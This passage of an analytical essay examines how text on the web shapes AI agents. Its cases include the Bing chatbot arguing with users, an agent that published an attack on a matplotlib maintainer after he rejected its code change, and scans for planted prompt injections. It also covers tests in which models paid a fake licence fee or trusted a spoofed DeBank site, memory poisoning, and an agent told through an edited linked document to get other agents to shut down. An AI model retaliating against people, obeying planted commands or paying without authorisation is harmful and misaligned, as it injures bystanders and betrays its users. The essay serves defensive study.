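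Text about the chatbot almost certainly entered its context, because its replies referred to that text. It is less clear that the chatbot was acting out a description of itself. The early reports said it had secret rules that people had got around, but did not describe it as vindictive. A character in a story who learns that a stranger has published its secrets will probably resent the stranger, and a model continuing the story may write that resentment even if no one has described the model as resentful.

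The chatbot also argued with users about matters unrelated to its reputation, including what year it was. Microsoft attributed many of the strange replies to very long conversations and to the model's tendency to mirror a user's tone. xAI later gave a similar explanation for Grok. By the middle of the month, newspapers were describing the chatbot as unhinged, and such descriptions could have fed back into its behaviour. Microsoft then limited conversations to five turns, so there was little time to observe such an effect.

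### The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026 an agent's persona file drew attention for a similar reason. This case involved a real person, whereas the executive in Anthropic's blackmail tests was fictional. An AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun proposed a small change to speed up Matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the proposal because the project had reserved the task for human newcomers. The agent then looked into his background and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and of protecting his own position.

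The agent ran on OpenClaw, which lets people leave an agent working on their own computer. Its operator later came forward anonymously and released its persona file. The file flattered the agent's programming ability and told it to hold strong opinions and not to back down when it was right. It also told the agent not to be unpleasant, and didn't mention matplotlib or attacks on critics. The operator denied ordering the post.

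The file may have contributed to the post, since a character who never backs down is more likely to retaliate after a rejection. Written policies did change models' choices in the experiments by Babu and colleagues. But there were other possible causes. The operator had given the agent a public blog and very little supervision. Open-source developers have argued about gatekeeping for decades, so the training data probably contains many angry posts like this one, which typically start with a rejected proposal. The operator also said that the agent had switched between models from several companies, which makes it hard to know which model wrote the post. A person may even have directed the agent, since the only evidence against this is the operator's own statement.

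An experiment could separate these causes by giving many agents the same rejection, half with this persona file and half with OpenClaw's default one. If both groups attacked the maintainer equally often, the file would not be the cause. The agent posted an apology after public criticism, which shows that the file didn't completely determine its behaviour.

The file was private and the agent had no public reputation before the dispute, so this isn't persona hyperstition. But the operator wasn't sure who had written every line of the file, and suspected that some had changed after the agent joined Moltbook. If so, the case is closer to persona hyperstition, because text by strangers had become part of the agent's standing description of itself, as happened to the agent in *Autoreflection*. However, the operator is anonymous, was guessing, and had reason to shift some of the blame.

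### Planted commands on the open web

Text that tries to steer an agent's choices is easier to look for than text that changes its character. In April 2026 Google and the security company Forcepoint each reported on instructions that people had planted in web pages.

Google searched for instructions planted for AI systems in Common Crawl, a public archive that saves 2 to 3 billion web pages a month. It first looked for typical phrases, such as ones that address the reader as an AI. It then used its Gemini model to flag passages that seemed out of place on the page, and people checked the results. Many of the planted instructions were pranks, such as a hidden request to change the tone of a summary. Some site owners wanted summaries to include helpful context, or wanted AI agents to stay away. Others told AI assistants to promote their business over competitors, the same aim as the payroll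 vendor's but written as a command. Google found only a few attempts to steal data, and considered the commands for deleting a user's files unlikely to work.

Detections in the malicious category rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no absolute numbers, so the rise could be from a very small base. The archive's monthly size also varies by up to half, and Google doesn't say whether it allowed for this. The scan left out most social media, where strangers' text about a product or chatbot spreads fastest.

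*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, written by Sewani for Forcepoint, analyses ten live pages that his team found using a similar list of phrases. The most serious gave complete steps for sending $5,000 through PayPal. Several others look more like jokes or puzzles than crimes, although Sewani describes them in the language of cyberattacks. One asked for a poem about corn, one told models to keep mentioning cows, and one told the model not to reveal "the flag", which suggests it belongs to a hacking puzzle. Sewani writes that an agent reads the page and a real-world action follows, but he documents only the planted text, not an agent that obeyed it.

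Sewani sees a template that appeared on several sites as a sign of organised tools, but Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* concludes from the two reports that neither team found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. Forcepoint sells protection against these attacks, and Sewani's article ends by telling customers that the company's products block the pages he lists.

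Both searches produced many false alarms because security researchers quote the same phrases when they write about attacks. Palo Alto Networks, another security company, opens its online report on planted instructions with a harmless instruction of its own, which asks AI agents to treat the article as educational and not to follow the commands in it.

The searches must also have missed many cases because they began with known phrases. They couldn't find commands in new wording, let alone boasts or unflattering descriptions of chatbots, so the results can't be used to estimate how common adversarial framing is. For an estimate, researchers would have to decide which sales claims on the web were written for AI agents, and the text alone rarely shows that.

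### A fake licence and a fake website

Three months later, Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* described two campaigns and tested agents on them. Zscaler is also a security vendor, and its report lists its platform's detection name for the attack.

The first campaign used a site that imitated the documentation of a Python library. The attacker filled it with search terms so that an agent with a coding problem would find it. In text hidden from human visitors, the attacker claimed that the agent needed a $3 licence key to fix an error and explained how to pay. The attacker repeated the claim in the page's structured data, a machine-readable summary for search engines. Some agents may give this data more weight than ordinary text. Zscaler linked the site to ten code repositories, each pointing to a similar site.

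Zscaler gave an agent a browser, a payment tool and no spending limit, and ran it on 26 models in a closed environment without real money. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and two Llama models paid. These results come from Zscaler's own test, although the company calls them evidence of "measurable real-world impact". The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but none in the small amount the site requested, so they may have come from other frauds. Zscaler's Amit Banker told SC Media that he suspects the attacker kept the price low to stay within agents' spending limits.

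This attack's wording is more interesting than its use of hidden text. In TRAP, the planted instructions were unrelated to the user's task. Here the payment looks like an ordinary step in the task, because software often needs a licence and the visible page included the same payment request for human visitors. An agent might have paid after reading that page alone. Zscaler didn't test a version without the hidden instructions, so its result doesn't show whether the four models obeyed a command or believed a false claim.

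It is also hard to tell how safe the other 22 models are. Zscaler doesn't report how many times it ran each one. If it ran each model only once, a model that pays one time in five would still have had an 80 per cent chance of passing. Zscaler also doesn't report whether the models that didn't pay noticed the fraud or just failed to use the payment tool.

The second campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, at an address that differed from the real one only in its ending. Its hidden text combined a command to ignore earlier instructions with made-up signs of trustworthiness, and the structured data named the real company as the publisher. Zscaler asked the models which sites they would trust for DeBank, in three situations:

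- When the real site was among the pages, none of the 26 models accepted the fake.
- When the models saw the fake with other web pages but not the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted it.
- When they saw only the fake, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it.

The real site apparently helped, which supports making agents compare sources, but with one failure in each of the other situations, the difference could be chance. It would also be strange if GPT-5.4 were easier to fool with extra pages than without them, which is another reason to repeat the runs. Zscaler also asked directly in its prompt which sites were trustworthy, and an agent trying to log in to DeBank for a user may never evaluate that.

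### False claims that stay in memory

If an agent saves a fake site's claims to memory, those claims can mislead it long after the site goes offline. Attacks that exploit this are called memory poisoning.

ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?* describes a proof of concept by Forcepoint, not an attack found in use. The target is a travel assistant that remembers booking advice between sessions. An attacker hides text in a page made to look like a travel advisory. A browser tool downloads the page, and a separate program converts it to plain text before the model reads it, which removes the formatting that would have shown that some of the text was hidden. The assistant saves the false advice as a useful fact and recommends the attacker's fake provider when the user later asks about travel.

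In this example, the developer could discard hidden text before the model reads the page. That wouldn't help if a payroll vendor's boast is in plain view and the agent saves it in its notes. Forcepoint recommends giving each new memory a risk score and rejecting suspicious ones or asking the user to confirm them. An ordinary compliment about a product would probably score low.

Checking a memory only when the agent saves it can also fail because the memory may link to a document that changes later. In a laboratory study, *Agents of Chaos* (2026), someone other than the agent's owner suggested to an agent called Ash that they write a constitution together for the chat channel it managed. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory file, and the other person later edited the document to add "holidays" on which Ash was to behave in particular ways. On one of them, a supposed security test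 day, Ash was to try to get other agents to shut down. The researchers thought that holidays would arouse less suspicion than explicit rules. A risk score calculated when Ash saved the link would have covered only the harmless first version.
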